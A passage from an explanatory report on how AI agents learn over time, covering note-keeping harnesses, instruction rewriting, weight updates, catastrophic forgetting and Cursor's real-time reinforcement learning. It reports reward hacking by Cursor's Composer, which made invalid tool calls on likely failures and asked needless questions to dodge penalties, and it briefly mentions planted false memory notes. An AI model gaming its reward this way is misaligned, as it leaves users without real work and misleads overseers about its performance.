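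An agent that only stores facts about each supplier would have a forward transfer near zero. The Berkeley researchers found a similar pattern when they had a small language model work through companies' annual reports year by year, from 2015 to 2020, and predict whether each company's shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. With a method called ACE, which keeps a written playbook of lessons, the model improved on past years but failed on future ones. With a method that retrains the weights while keeping the model close to its earlier version, it stayed at about 50% on past years and reached about 62% on future ones. The 62% may be partly luck, because share prices are hard to predict and few future years remained to test by the end.

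The same retraining method did badly at replacing outdated facts. The researchers took four monthly snapshots of Wikipedia and tested the model on facts that had changed between them and facts that had not. After retraining, the model's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions, did best on the changed facts, at 0.24, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GEPA had optimized the instructions on the changed facts alone, so the process didn't penalize lower scores on the others. All these results come from one model with 8 billion weights, and larger models may behave differently. The results suggest that a product can be good at one kind of learning and poor at another, and that a buyer should ask which kind the work requires.

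### Learning without an agent at Bosch

Continual learning does not require an agent, or even a language model. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested it on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Predictive maintenance means using data from machines to estimate when they will need attention, so that a factory can act before they break down. Whenever a new configuration entered production, the prediction model had to learn from its data while remaining accurate for the older configurations still in production. Researchers call this domain-incremental learning, in which the task stays the same while the kind of data changes.

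The obvious solution is to keep all the data and train a new model on everything each time. Feuerriegel explains that this is often infeasible in high-volume manufacturing, because the machines generate too much data to store and process repeatedly. The study therefore combined continual learning with robust optimization, which looks for solutions that hold up under unfavourable conditions. It compared continual learning with several alternatives:

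- Fine-tuning on the new data risks making the model forget the old configurations.
- Domain adaptation adjusts a model built for one kind of data so that it works on another.
- Online learning updates the model as data arrives.
- Configuration-specific models keep each configuration separate. New training can't overwrite an old model, but a new configuration gains nothing from what the others have taught.

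The continual learning methods predicted better than these baselines and led to lower maintenance costs, with cost-related indicators down by more than 40%. That figure compares methods with one another, so it does not mean that Bosch's maintenance bill fell by 40%. The advantage may be smaller where storage is not a problem. Five years of invoices take up little space, so an accounts department could probably keep them all and retrain from scratch.

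Still, the study is good evidence that a system can learn from a changing business and save money without being an agent. The Bosch models estimate when maintenance is due but do not choose their own steps. Similarly, LEAP learns every night but follows a fixed procedure.

The reverse combination is just as possible, provided that "adaptive" means a change that outlasts the session. In the broadest sense, every agent adapts, since each result can affect its next step. Once the change has to last, the two properties come apart:

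| | No lasting adaptation | Lasting adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent** | Accounts agent that starts every session with the same 3,000 tokens | Accounts agent that saves and reloads notes on suppliers |
| **Not an agent** | Fixed invoice workflow | Bosch's maintenance models; LEAP |

The OECD has suggested that policymakers classify systems separately by how autonomous and how adaptive they are. A demonstration of an agent solving a hard problem on its own therefore gives a buyer no evidence that it will solve the next one faster.

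## How can an agent adapt while its model stays the same?

An agent can become faster or more accurate without changing its model's weights. The weights determine how the model responds to a given text, but the harness controls which text the model receives. If the harness supplies more useful text with the next invoice, the agent may handle that invoice better.

Researchers call this in-context learning, which means that examples or experience in the context improve a model's performance while its weights stay the same. It works because a model computes the likely next tokens from all the text so far. Suppose the context lists three of the hinge supplier's invoice totals beside the payments that settled them: 84,000 and $840, 120,000 and $1,200, 310,000 and $3,100. If a fourth line begins with 500,000, the first three make "$5,000" a much more likely continuation. Because the model itself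 hasn't changed, the benefit is lost if the harness leaves the list out next time.

Putting examples in the context can improve a model's accuracy a lot. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had an open-weight model read descriptions of legal cases and predict the criminal charge, out of 215 possibilities. It was right 7% of the time with no examples, 21% with eight, and 29% with all the available ones. But on nine other classification tasks, where the model already did fairly well, average accuracy rose only from 67.0% with no examples to 69.6% with 32, and fell back to 68.2% with all of them. A person or a program therefore has to choose what goes into the context.

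### The update rule

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, write the general procedure as a single rule:

c(t+1) = f(c(t), history)

Here c(t) is the state of the harness at step t, including its instructions, notes, skill files and control code. The history contains the tasks so far, what the agent did in each, and whether it succeeded. The function f turns the current harness and the history into the harness for the next task. Most methods use only part of the history. The weights don't appear in the rule because they stay fixed.

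Suppose f works as follows for the accounts agent. After each invoice, the harness sends the model the current rules and a record of the run, and prompts it to revise the rules to help with future invoices. At the start, c(0) contains nothing about currencies.

| Invoice | Rule in the context | What the agent does | Rule that f produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinges; total 500,000; order for $5,000 | c(0): none | Looks up old payments, infers that the total is in cents, pays $5,000 | c(1): "The hinge supplier quotes in cents. Divide its totals by 100." |
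| Hinges; total 250,000; order for $2,500 | c(1) | Pays $2,500 without looking up old payments | c(2): "A total with no currency sign is in cents. Divide it by 100." |
| Screws; total 900, no currency sign; order for $900 | c(2) | Requests a payment of $9 | Depends on the feedback |

The rule in c(1) is correct and saves a step. The rule in c(2) fits both hinge invoices equally well and seems more useful because it covers more suppliers, but nearly all the other suppliers quote in dollars. A capable model might detect that 900 already matches the order and not apply the c(2) rule, but having that rule in its context makes the mistake more likely.

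f's next step depends on how the harness measures success. If the company's software rejects any payment that differs from the order, the history records a failure, and f can limit the rule to the hinge supplier. If the harness counts every payment that the bank accepts as a success, the history shows three successes in a row. The $9 payment then looks like more evidence for the rule, and the agent keeps underpaying.

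### Replaying past attempts

The simplest version of f saves each attempt and shows it to the model again when a similar task comes up. Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, ExpRAG, in *Evo-Memory*. After each task, the harness stores the task, the agent's answer and whether it was correct. When a new task arrives, the harness searches the store for similar ones and adds those records to the context. This requires one search and a somewhat longer context, but no model has to write a summary.

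With ExpRAG, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and tool use rose from 0.54 to 0.59. Its score rose from 0.55 to 0.70 on a set of graduate-level questions but stayed at 0.17 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Past answers may help little when each problem needs a new idea. ExpRAG also beat some more elaborate designs, including Mem0 and LangMem, two memory packages that developers can add to an agent. These averaged 0.55 and 0.49 in the same test, so LangMem did worse than having no memory.

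An agent can also keep only its successful attempts. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes an agent that does this and retrieves different attempts at each decision, depending on the situation. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation, this raised the success rate more than replacing the agent's model, gpt-4o-mini, with the stronger gpt-4o did.

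However, whole attempts are long, and much of their content is irrelevant to the next task. The run on invoice 7731 added 1,200 tokens to the context, and probably only the remark about cents would help with another hinge invoice.

### Saving lessons as notes

ReasoningBank, a method that Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, developed largely at Google, stores short lessons and retrieves them when they seem relevant. It works as follows:

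1. A separate model converts the new task's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts on similar subjects.
2. The harness compares this list with the embeddings of all past tasks. It measures the cosine of the angle between two lists, treating each as an arrow, so that arrows pointing the same way score 1 and arrows at right angles score 0.
3. It takes the notes from the single most similar past task and adds them to the agent's instructions. It also asks the agent to consider, at each step, whether the notes apply.
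4. The agent does the task.
5. The same model, working from different instructions, reads the record and judges whether the attempt succeeded. It has no answer key.
6. The model then writes up to three notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. A success yields a strategy to repeat, and a failure yields a mistake to avoid. The harness adds the notes to the store and never removes any.

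In one test task, a user asks for the date of their first purchase from an online shop. Without notes, the agent opened the list of recent orders and gave the latest date on it. With a note from an earlier task, it went to the full order history and found the right date.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the method on 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8%, while a version that replayed successful past attempts instead of using notes reached 42.1%. The method raised the rate by 7.2 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 4.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may already avoid some of the mistakes the notes correct.

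Judging an attempt and writing the notes took about 3,700 tokens per task, but the agent needed fewer steps, so total token use rose by only about 4%. On the shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 46.5% of the time with notes from successes alone and 49.7% when it also had notes from failures.

Commercial products such as Claude Code also keep notes. The notes are text, so anyone who can edit them can correct or delete a wrong line. A buyer should find out who has that access, and whether a person or a program checks each new note before the agent relies on it. In ReasoningBank, the only check is the model's own judgement of whether it succeeded at the task.

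### Rewriting the instructions

ReasoningBank adds notes to the agent's standing instructions without changing the existing text, whereas GEPA rewrites the instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed GEPA for agents and for workflows with several model calls.

To use GEPA, a developer must supply a set of example tasks and a program that scores the answers and comments on them. A comment might list the documents a search failed to find or give the error message from some code. GEPA sets some of the examples aside for validation. It then picks a version of the instructions, runs the system with it on a small batch of the remaining examples, and gives a model the record of the run with the scores and comments. The model identifies what went wrong and writes a new version. If the new version does better on the same batch, GEPA scores it on the validation examples and adds it to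 a pool of candidates. The cycle repeats until it reaches the limit on attempts, and GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score.

GEPA keeps versions that do best on at least one validation example, and when choosing which to improve next, it picks those that lead on more examples more often. If it always picked the version with the highest average, it could spend its whole budget on small variations of one idea. For the accounts agent, a version that was mediocre overall but best at invoices with several currencies would stay in the pool, and later versions could build on it. On four tasks, the average gain was 12.4 points with this method, compared with 6.1 when always picking the highest average.

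One of the test systems searched in stages to answer questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The original instruction for its second search was one line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version is about a page long. According to this version, the first search usually finds only one of the articles needed, and the second should look for what is missing. For instance, if the first article gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the system should search for the region.

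With Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, GEPA raised accuracy on these questions from 42.3% to 62.3% after 6,871 attempts. A form of reinforcement learning that trains the weights reached only 43.3% after 24,000 attempts. Across six tasks, GEPA averaged 54.9% and reinforcement learning 48.9%, although reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 running GEPA on all six tasks with another model, GPT-4.1 mini.

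Many companies will find it harder to supply the examples. The Wikipedia system used 150 for learning and 300 for validation, each with a known answer. An accounts department could probably assemble such a set from its many paid invoices, but a department that writes sales proposals might not be able to, because nobody can say for certain which past proposals were right.

A developer normally runs GEPA before putting the resulting instructions to use, as with ESCROW's written skills. A ReasoningBank agent, by contrast, can use a lesson on the next task.

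### Letting a coding agent rewrite the harness

Meta-Harness extends the same idea from the instructions to the whole harness. A coding agent can change how the system searches its records, what it stores, what it puts in the context and the order in which it does things. Lee and colleagues used Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, as the coding agent. The model that did the tasks varied between tests, but its weights stayed fixed.

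The system keeps a folder for every harness tried so far, with its code, its scores and a complete record of what happened when it ran. One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of these records, far more than fits in a context, so the coding agent searches the folders and opens what it needs. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files before each proposal. The agent then writes a new harness, and the system checks that it has the right form, runs it on a set of search tasks and stores the results in a new folder. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses and takes a few hours.

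Access to the full records seems to matter most. When the coding agent could see only the code and scores of earlier harnesses, its best harness for classifying texts reached 41.3% accuracy on the search tasks. Adding written summaries of the runs did not help, with the best harness reaching 38.7%. With the full records, the best harness reached 56.7%. The summaries may have left out details needed to explain the failures.

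On separate test tasks, the harness that Meta-Harness produced averaged 48.6% accuracy across three kinds of classification. ACE, the best harness designed by people, averaged 40.9% and used more than four times as much context. Most of the improvement came from predicting criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On a chemistry task, the new harness did slightly worse than ACE.

Lee and colleagues also ran the method on TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 difficult tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. The resulting harness solved 76.4% of them with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for one of the hand-built harnesses that the search started from. In this experiment, the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks, so the result is weaker evidence of how the harness would do on new ones. Lee and colleagues checked for answers written into the code,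 both by hand and with automated searches. Such checks are easier with a harness than with weights, because a person can read the code.

The original method keeps every working candidate in its folders and chooses among them at the end. Chen and colleagues adapted it for an agent that works through a sequence of tasks and added a gate that accepts an edit only if it improves accuracy on validation tasks. The gate can catch a bad rule only if the validation tasks expose it. If the validation set for the accounts agent contained only hinge invoices, the gate would accept the rule that every total without a currency sign is in cents. One screw invoice in the set would reveal the mistake.

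In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the gate let a harmful edit through in much this way. The agent first worked on requests that left out necessary details and learned to ask the user for them, which it did in 60.8% of test runs. It then moved on to complete requests, where unnecessary questions counted against it. An edit that passed the gate replaced the advice to ask for details with instructions to act immediately. When the researchers tested the agent on incomplete requests again, it asked for the missing details in only 8.5% of runs.

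### Built-in limits

All four methods have to fit what the agent has learned into a limited context. A store of notes can grow almost without limit, but the harness can show the model only a few at a time. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that an old note can become inaccessible without being deleted, because newer ones rank above it in the search. Summarizing the notes saves space but permanently loses details. Showing the model more notes isn't necessarily better. On WebArena's shopping tasks, the success rate with ReasoningBank was 49.7% with notes from one past task and 44.4% with notes from four, compared with 39.0% without any notes.

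Retrieval can also fail because similarly worded requests may need different advice. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the complete and incomplete requests used the same tools and nearly the same language. On average, a request was as similar to its closest match in the other group as to its closest match in its own, with a cosine of about 0.84 in both cases. Once ReasoningBank had notes on both groups, about half of its searches returned a note from the wrong one. Requiring a higher similarity would not fix this, because the scores were the same. The hinge supplier's invoices would cause a similar problem after the supplier's switch to dollars, since old and new invoices look almost identical, but in that case the harness could at least search by date.

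An agent with one set of instructions for everything doesn't have to find the right note, but advice for one kind of work then affects all the others. After 100 database tasks, GEPA's instructions included exploring the database and testing queries before answering. The agent behaved similarly on requests unrelated to databases, and tended to call lookup tools when it should have asked the user a question. As GEPA learned from those requests, it condensed seven sections of database advice, totaling 3,386 characters, into one section of 1,034. A company could reduce such interference by keeping separate instructions for invoices, contracts and customer emails, if it can reliably sort work into those categories.

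Every method that learns from its results also depends on knowing whether an attempt succeeded. ReasoningBank tolerates some error in that judgment. Its judge was right about 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, and when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges that were right between 70% and 90% of the time, the agent did about equally well with all of them. But the simulated judges' mistakes were random. A judge that approved every underpayment would make the same mistake each time, and the resulting notes would reinforce one another. An attacker who can plant a false note could cause similar damage.

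An experiment with GEPA shows how much the outcome depends on the score. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the scoring, so that GEPA searched for instructions that made the model do worse while still describing the task correctly. It found instructions padded with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. These cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of the answer. A company might well choose a harmful score without meaning to. For example, if it rewarded an accounts agent for closing invoices quickly, it could get instructions that skip the checks.

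Finally, better text can help a given model only so much. Jiang and colleagues note that changing the components around a model costs less than training it, but that the model's abilities limit the result. With ReasoningBank, the small open-weight model Gemma 3 12B improved from 17.1% to 24.1% on the shopping tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got 39.0% without any notes.

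## Can a model's weights learn while it is in use?

An engineer could run a training step after every invoice, using the same kind of algorithm that trained the model. Few companies do this with a deployed language model. A training step that teaches the model one thing can make it worse at others. Each step also costs money, depends on unreliable feedback, and produces a new version of the model that somebody has to test.

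### Catastrophic forgetting

A toy version of the accounts agent shows how new training can erase an earlier ability. It has a single weight, w, and pays w times the invoice total. The hinge supplier quotes in cents, so training on its invoices has set w to 0.01. Training then continues on invoices from a screw supplier that quotes in dollars, for which the right value is 1. Each training step moves w halfway to the right value for the current invoice.

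| Screw invoices so far | w | Payment on a $900 screw invoice | Payment on an $840 hinge invoice (total 84,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | $9 | $840 |
| 1 | 0.505 | $455 | $42,420 |
| 5 | 0.969 | $872 | $81,401 |
| 10 | 0.999 | $899 | $83,919 |

No single value of w suits both suppliers. Real models have billions of weights, so some setting usually handles both tasks, but training on the new task alone may not find it. With a second weight, u, that applies only to screws, the toy model pays w times the total for hinges and w + u times the total for screws. Setting w to 0.01 and u to 0.99 would get every invoice right. But both weights contribute equally to the error on a screw invoice, so training on screws changes them by the same amount and stops at w = 0.505 and u = 0.495. The screw payments are now correct, but the company pays $42,420 for the $840 hinge invoice.

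The problem is much older than language models. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* traces it to McCloskey and Cohen, who described "catastrophic interference" in neural networks in 1989, and to a 1999 article by French. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Dohare and colleagues described a related problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network trained on many tasks becomes worse at learning new ones.

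Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, sort the traditional remedies into three families:

- Rehearsal mixes old examples into the new training. In the toy model, some hinge invoices would pull w back to 0.01 and leave u to make up the difference. The developer has to store the old data, which takes space and can raise privacy problems.
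- Regularization penalizes changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. With a heavy penalty on w, nearly all the learning would happen in u. This needs no old data, but something has to estimate which weights matter.
- Architecture-based methods freeze the old weights and add new ones for each task, as if the developer had created u when the screw supplier arrived. Forgetting can be close to zero, but the model grows, and learning one task helps less with the others.

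### Noise, cost and testing

Feedback from ordinary work is often wrong or irrelevant. A clerk may approve a bad payment in a hurry, or cancel a good one because the company is short of cash. Even with accurate feedback, it takes many tasks to tell whether an agent has improved. If an agent succeeds about half the time, chance alone typically moves its measured success rate by five percentage points over 100 tasks, and by one point over 2,500. A company that handles 100 invoices a day would need weeks of results to detect an improvement of two points.

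Cost is a bigger obstacle if each customer gets its own version of the model. Providers serve many users from one copy of the weights and process their requests together. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from 2026, points out that separate weights for each user would break this arrangement. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-weight model takes up about 16 gigabytes, so 1,000 customized copies would need about 16 terabytes, and the largest models are much bigger. Small adapters such as LoRA's reduce the storage, but the provider still has to train and keep track of them.

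Training an agent also takes a lot of computation because its attempts are long. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker describes training the programming model Composer across thousands of specialized chips. A single attempt at a task could take hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens and hundreds of tool calls.

Finally, every update creates a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights). Nobody can check the new weights by reading them, so someone has to run the checkpoint on test tasks. Earlier test results, including safety results, come from a version no longer in use.

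### How attempts become a weight update

Developers who do train agents on their own work often use reinforcement learning. A common form is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task:

1. The model attempts one task several times. Its choice of tokens is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program scores each attempt.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the attempt's advantage.
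4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of the change keeps one batch from moving the model too far.

Suppose the accounts agent attempts invoice 7731 eight times in a copy of the payment system and pays the right amount in two of those attempts. A correct payment scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Each success gets more weight than each failure because successes were rarer. If the agent had succeeded six times out of eight, each success would have had an advantage of only +0.58.

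If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even if some attempts came close. Every token in an attempt also gets the same credit. If the model succeeds once by looking up old payments and once by a lucky guess, GRPO reinforces both attempts. It relies on lucky guesses failing often enough over thousands of tasks to cancel out.

Noisy scores weaken that hope. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a paper by Berkeley researchers, reports that a model trained with GRPO to predict share prices from annual reports became less accurate on both past and future years. The paper explains that when the score is noisy, the algorithm may reinforce the wrong answer. On the changed Wikipedia facts, where the score was clearer, GRPO adapted better than the other methods that update the weights.

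Self-distillation gives the model more detailed feedback. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities that another, the teacher, assigns to each possible next token. In self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher, but as the teacher it has extra help in its context, such as a worked example.

For invoice 7731, the help could be the note that the hinge supplier quotes in cents. Suppose the model gives the correct payment a probability of 95% with the note and 40% without it. The usual measure of this gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which multiplies each of the teacher's probabilities by the logarithm of its ratio to the student's and adds up the results:

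0.95 × ln(0.95/0.40) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.60) ≈ 0.70

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the divergence, so that the model handles the invoice without the note much as it did with it. In effect, this moves the note's lesson from the context into the weights.

The teacher can also be an earlier checkpoint of the model, and distillation then helps prevent forgetting. The Berkeley researchers tested this version on three unrelated subjects in sequence, which were using software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. It was the only one of their eight methods that finished at or above its starting score on all three. GEPA, which rewrites the instructions, improved by almost 40% on the financial questions and then lost nearly all of that gain while learning biology. However, the pull toward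 an earlier checkpoint is a handicap when that checkpoint is out of date, and this method was the one that did badly at replacing old Wikipedia facts.

### Combining fast and slow learning

If an agent's instructions can hold some of what it learns, its weights don't have to change as much. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) presented this idea in *Learning, Fast and Slow* at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Their method, Fast-Slow Training, treats the instructions as "fast weights", which are easy to change, and the model's actual weights as slow ones.

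Each cycle starts with GEPA, which uses upcoming training tasks to produce four or eight different instructions. These stay fixed for six rounds of reinforcement learning. In each round, the model attempts every task several times, using each instruction equally often. The algorithm compares all the attempts at a task as one group, so it reinforces whatever worked, whether the cause was a better instruction or a luckier choice of tokens. Then GEPA runs again with the updated model.

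Tiwari and colleagues compared Fast-Slow Training with reinforcement learning alone, mostly on Qwen3 8B. Fast-Slow Training matched reinforcement learning's best score in a third as many training steps on two tasks, predicting the output of computer code and checking claims against several documents. The gap was smaller in mathematics, where reinforcement learning needed 1.4 times as many steps. Curves fitted to the results suggest that Fast-Slow Training would also level off at higher scores, with 47.4% against 43.0% on code, 49.2% against 46.4% on mathematics, and 25.0% against 17.3% on checking claims.

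At equal scores, the KL divergence from the original model was up to 70% lower. Earlier research had linked a larger divergence to more forgetting. But models trained by the two methods scored about the same on tests outside the training subject, so the smaller divergence brought no obvious advantage there.

The advantage was clearer when the model had to learn something else afterwards. Tiwari and colleagues trained one model on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone and another with Fast-Slow Training, then trained both to check claims using ordinary reinforcement learning. The first model dropped to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. The second learned nearly as well as a model with no mathematics training. In another experiment, the task changed every 200 steps, from checking claims to code to physics. During the code stage, reinforcement learning alone rose from 18.5%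 to a peak of 21.1%, while Fast-Slow Training gained 21.3 points and finished at 39.8%.

Written feedback seems to help most at the start, when a model almost never succeeds and so its scores contain little information. On an artificial puzzle about finding a path through a network, reinforcement learning scored near zero for about 250 steps. Fast-Slow Training began to score at around step 50, because the feedback showed where each path had gone wrong and GEPA could put that into the instructions.

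These results come from training runs on tasks with known answers or scoring guides, not from a product that learns while in use. To build such a product, a company would still need reliable scores, the computing power to train a model, and tests for each checkpoint.

Other researchers have built models whose weights change during use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two designs from Google Research. Titans adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when it predicts the input badly. Hope updates different parts of the model at different rates, so that new information enters the fast parts first and can gradually influence the slower ones. One test required a model to learn two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost much of the first language, but a version with three of Hope's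 memory levels kept nearly all of it. The largest model trained from scratch with either design had 1.3 billion weights, so it is uncertain how well the designs would work in the much larger models that companies sell.

### Cursor's "real-time RL"

The best-documented commercial case is Cursor, a code editor with AI features. Its developers first tried frequent weight updates on Tab, a model that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, which produced a huge supply of accepted and rejected suggestions.

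In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. So the model does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward was more complicated. For example, it took account of the suggestion's size.

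The training method needs data from the version it is improving, because an older version would have made different suggestions. Cursor therefore repeatedly released a new checkpoint, collected users' reactions and used them for the next update, with each cycle taking 1.5 to 2 hours. The model it released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If nothing else changed, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

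Tasks for Composer, Cursor's programming agent, are harder because each one takes many steps. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar cycle for it in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). They argue that training on real use removes a source of error, because developers can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately, but not the programmer.

Each of Cursor's training cycles takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and converts the users' responses into rewards, which also depend partly on the edits the model makes. The training algorithm then adjusts all the weights. Before release, Cursor runs the new checkpoint on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check whether it does anything significantly worse than the previous version. If the results are good, the new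 checkpoint replaces the old one.

To see whether the updates helped, Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving some users one version and some another. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses were 10.3% faster. These gains are modest. For instance, if 80% of edits had previously survived, a relative increase of 2.28% would bring the figure to about 82%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error, but their measures record what people did with the code, which a benchmark cannot.

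The training also rewarded unwanted behaviour, a problem called reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

In the second, subtler case, Composer could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking the user a question instead of editing. Some questions are useful, since requests can be ambiguous, but the reward function never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Cursor's engineers noticed in their monitoring that the share of responses with edits was declining, and they changed the reward. Without that change, the share would have fallen steeply. Tab's reward had also let the model avoid a penalty by doing nothing, but a programmer can more easily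 do without a suggestion from Tab than an edit they have asked Composer to make.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with real users but also more likely to be caught, because people who need working code will notice it. This is plausible for broken tool calls, but less reassuring when users like the behaviour, such as writing code that looks finished but will cause trouble next year. In the second case, engineers also had to be watching the right chart to find the problem.

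Cursor trains one shared model in batches, so the system does not immediately learn each customer's business. If a company's programmers correct Composer's naming style, their corrections are combined with billions of tokens from everyone else, and the next checkpoint may follow the majority's style. Jackson and colleagues say the process needs large batches because the feedback is noisy. In March, they were only exploring ways to tailor the model to particular organizations.

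SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, completing the purchase in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported that Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November. Cursor describes a more conventional process for a newer model, Grok 4.6, with several stages of training before a named release. The March results apply to Composer 1.5 and may be of little use for understanding how the current product learns.

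RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* explains how other developers can reproduce Cursor's approach for a code-completion agent, using software that receives users' reactions and returns updated weights. In manufacturing, Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec has added continual learning to its image-recognition software so that it can adapt when production changes. Like the Bosch models that Feuerriegel studied, this software has a narrow task, for which new examples are easier to check than an agent's work on a whole software project.

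### Do the weights need to learn at all?

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks a system that stops learning after training lacks a central part of intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, interviewer Sonya Huang suggests that chatbots already learn through stored memories and in-context learning, and Sutton replies that "their weights never change."

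Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent, so training beforehand cannot cover everything. An agent's knowledge is always approximate, and the agent has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in. Javed accepts that context can hold some of what a system learns, but thinks the system must also be able to revise its basic skills. The example is people who lose their sense of where their limbs are and, over two or three years, learn to walk again by watching their feet.

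Javed counts Cursor's models as an example of continual learning but considers the method inefficient. Someone who wants to teach a model something specific has to compete with everyone else whose data is in the batch. Most uses also provide a single stream of experience instead of data from thousands of users, and a naive update on one example can damage what the model already knows.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". One part of the proposed cure gives each weight its own step size, so that most weights barely change when the model learns something new. In the toy accounts model, w would have a tiny step size and u a large one. The algorithm would have to learn the step sizes too. The other part, continual backprop, keeps adding units with random weights to the network, so that it always has new units to learn with. Javed says developers would have to train a new model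 from scratch to use these methods. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to do this, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. They describe the large-scale version as work for the next couple of years.

The opposing view is that a good enough harness makes weight learning unnecessary. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares weight learning to flapping wings, which aeroplanes turned out not to need. Contexts of a million tokens can hold a great deal about a company, retrieval can supply more, and agents can learn to manage their own context. In one method it describes, the agent splits off subtasks and keeps only their summaries, which cuts the context it needs at any moment by a factor of ten. Huang suggests keeping skills that everyone needs in the weights and whatever is specific to one user in the context.

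The essay also gives two reasons to doubt that this will be enough. Finding the right facts among millions of tokens is difficult, and in-context learning may only recombine concepts the model already has. If so, an agent could read every document in the company and still fail at work that requires a new way of thinking.

The experiments suggest that the answer depends on what the agent has to learn. Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of Fast-Slow Training's improvement came from the weights and how much from the instructions. In mathematics, almost all of it came from the weights, which raised accuracy from 20.0% to 47.2%. In checking claims, the new weights alone reached 11.6%, the new instructions alone 10.6%, and the two together 21.2%. The model used for mathematics was worse at following instructions to begin with, which may explain the difference as much as the subject does.

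The Berkeley researchers also found that either approach can help an agent whose own actions change its situation. They gave agents chains of tasks in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A written playbook of lessons raised a 32-billion-weight model's completion rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised an 8-billion-weight model's rate from zero to 40.0%. Both models did worse on longer chains, and the trained model completed 6.7% of those with ten steps.

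For the accounts agent, a dated note is a better place than the weights to record the hinge supplier's switch from cents to dollars. The note takes effect on the next invoice and affects no other supplier, and a clerk can correct it. Weight updates make more sense for a skill that a short note can't convey, such as reading badly scanned invoices, if the company has thousands of examples and a reliable way to score them.

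## Do agents get better with experience when this is measured?

Notes and weight updates are useful only if the agent's work improves, and a high score doesn't show that it has. A strong model might handle 90% of a company's invoices correctly on its first day and still handle 90% a year later. A score can also rise for reasons other than experience, such as easier invoices or a better model from the vendor.

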